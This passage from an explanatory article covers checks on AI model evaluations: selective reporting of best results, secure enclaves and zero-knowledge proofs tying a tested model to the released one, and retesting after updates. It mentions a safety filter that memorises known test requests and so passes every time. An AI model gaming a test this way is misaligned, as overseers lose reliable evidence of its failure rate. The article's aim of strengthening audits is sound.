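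None of these methods can reveal that a provider published only its best results, but an auditor with access to the provider's logs could find the tests it left out. The auditors whom companies are hiring under the White House accord could do this if their contracts let them see the logs. The Commission could combine both kinds of check, since it can demand a provider's documents and, under certain conditions, test the model.

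Technical proof could eventually replace some of this trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program in isolation and sign a statement of what it ran. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret data in it. Either could let Linnet's provider prove that a model with a given digital fingerprint scored 46 per cent on a test, without handing over the parameters. Customers could then ask for proof that the model answering their requests has the same fingerprint. For Llama 4, the two fingerprints would have differed, showing that the tested model was not the released one without the need for 2,000 published comparisons.

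Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools must become more efficient for very large calculations and easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at once. A proof also covers only the run that the provider chose to prove. The provider could run the test fifty times and prove the best result unless somebody fixed the test and the number of attempts in advance.

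### The version after the tested one

Providers keep changing their models, which is a practical difficulty for all five methods. An evaluator may finish a report on Linnet in March, and the provider may retrain the model in April to sound friendlier. Its refusals may then be as strong as before, or they may be easier to overcome. The 3,000 clean trials from March do not bound the failure rate of the April version, even if both versions are called Linnet.

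Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the version they tested after the provider has replaced it, so that others can repeat the tests. A second team could then find out whether a surprising result came from the model or from a mistake in the test. Access to the old version does not help customers, who are already using the new one. For them, the provider could give every version its own name and rerun a fixed set of tests before each update, including attacks that succeeded earlier. It should keep some of the test requests secret from its own training staff, because a filter that has memorised the 3,000 requests will pass every time.
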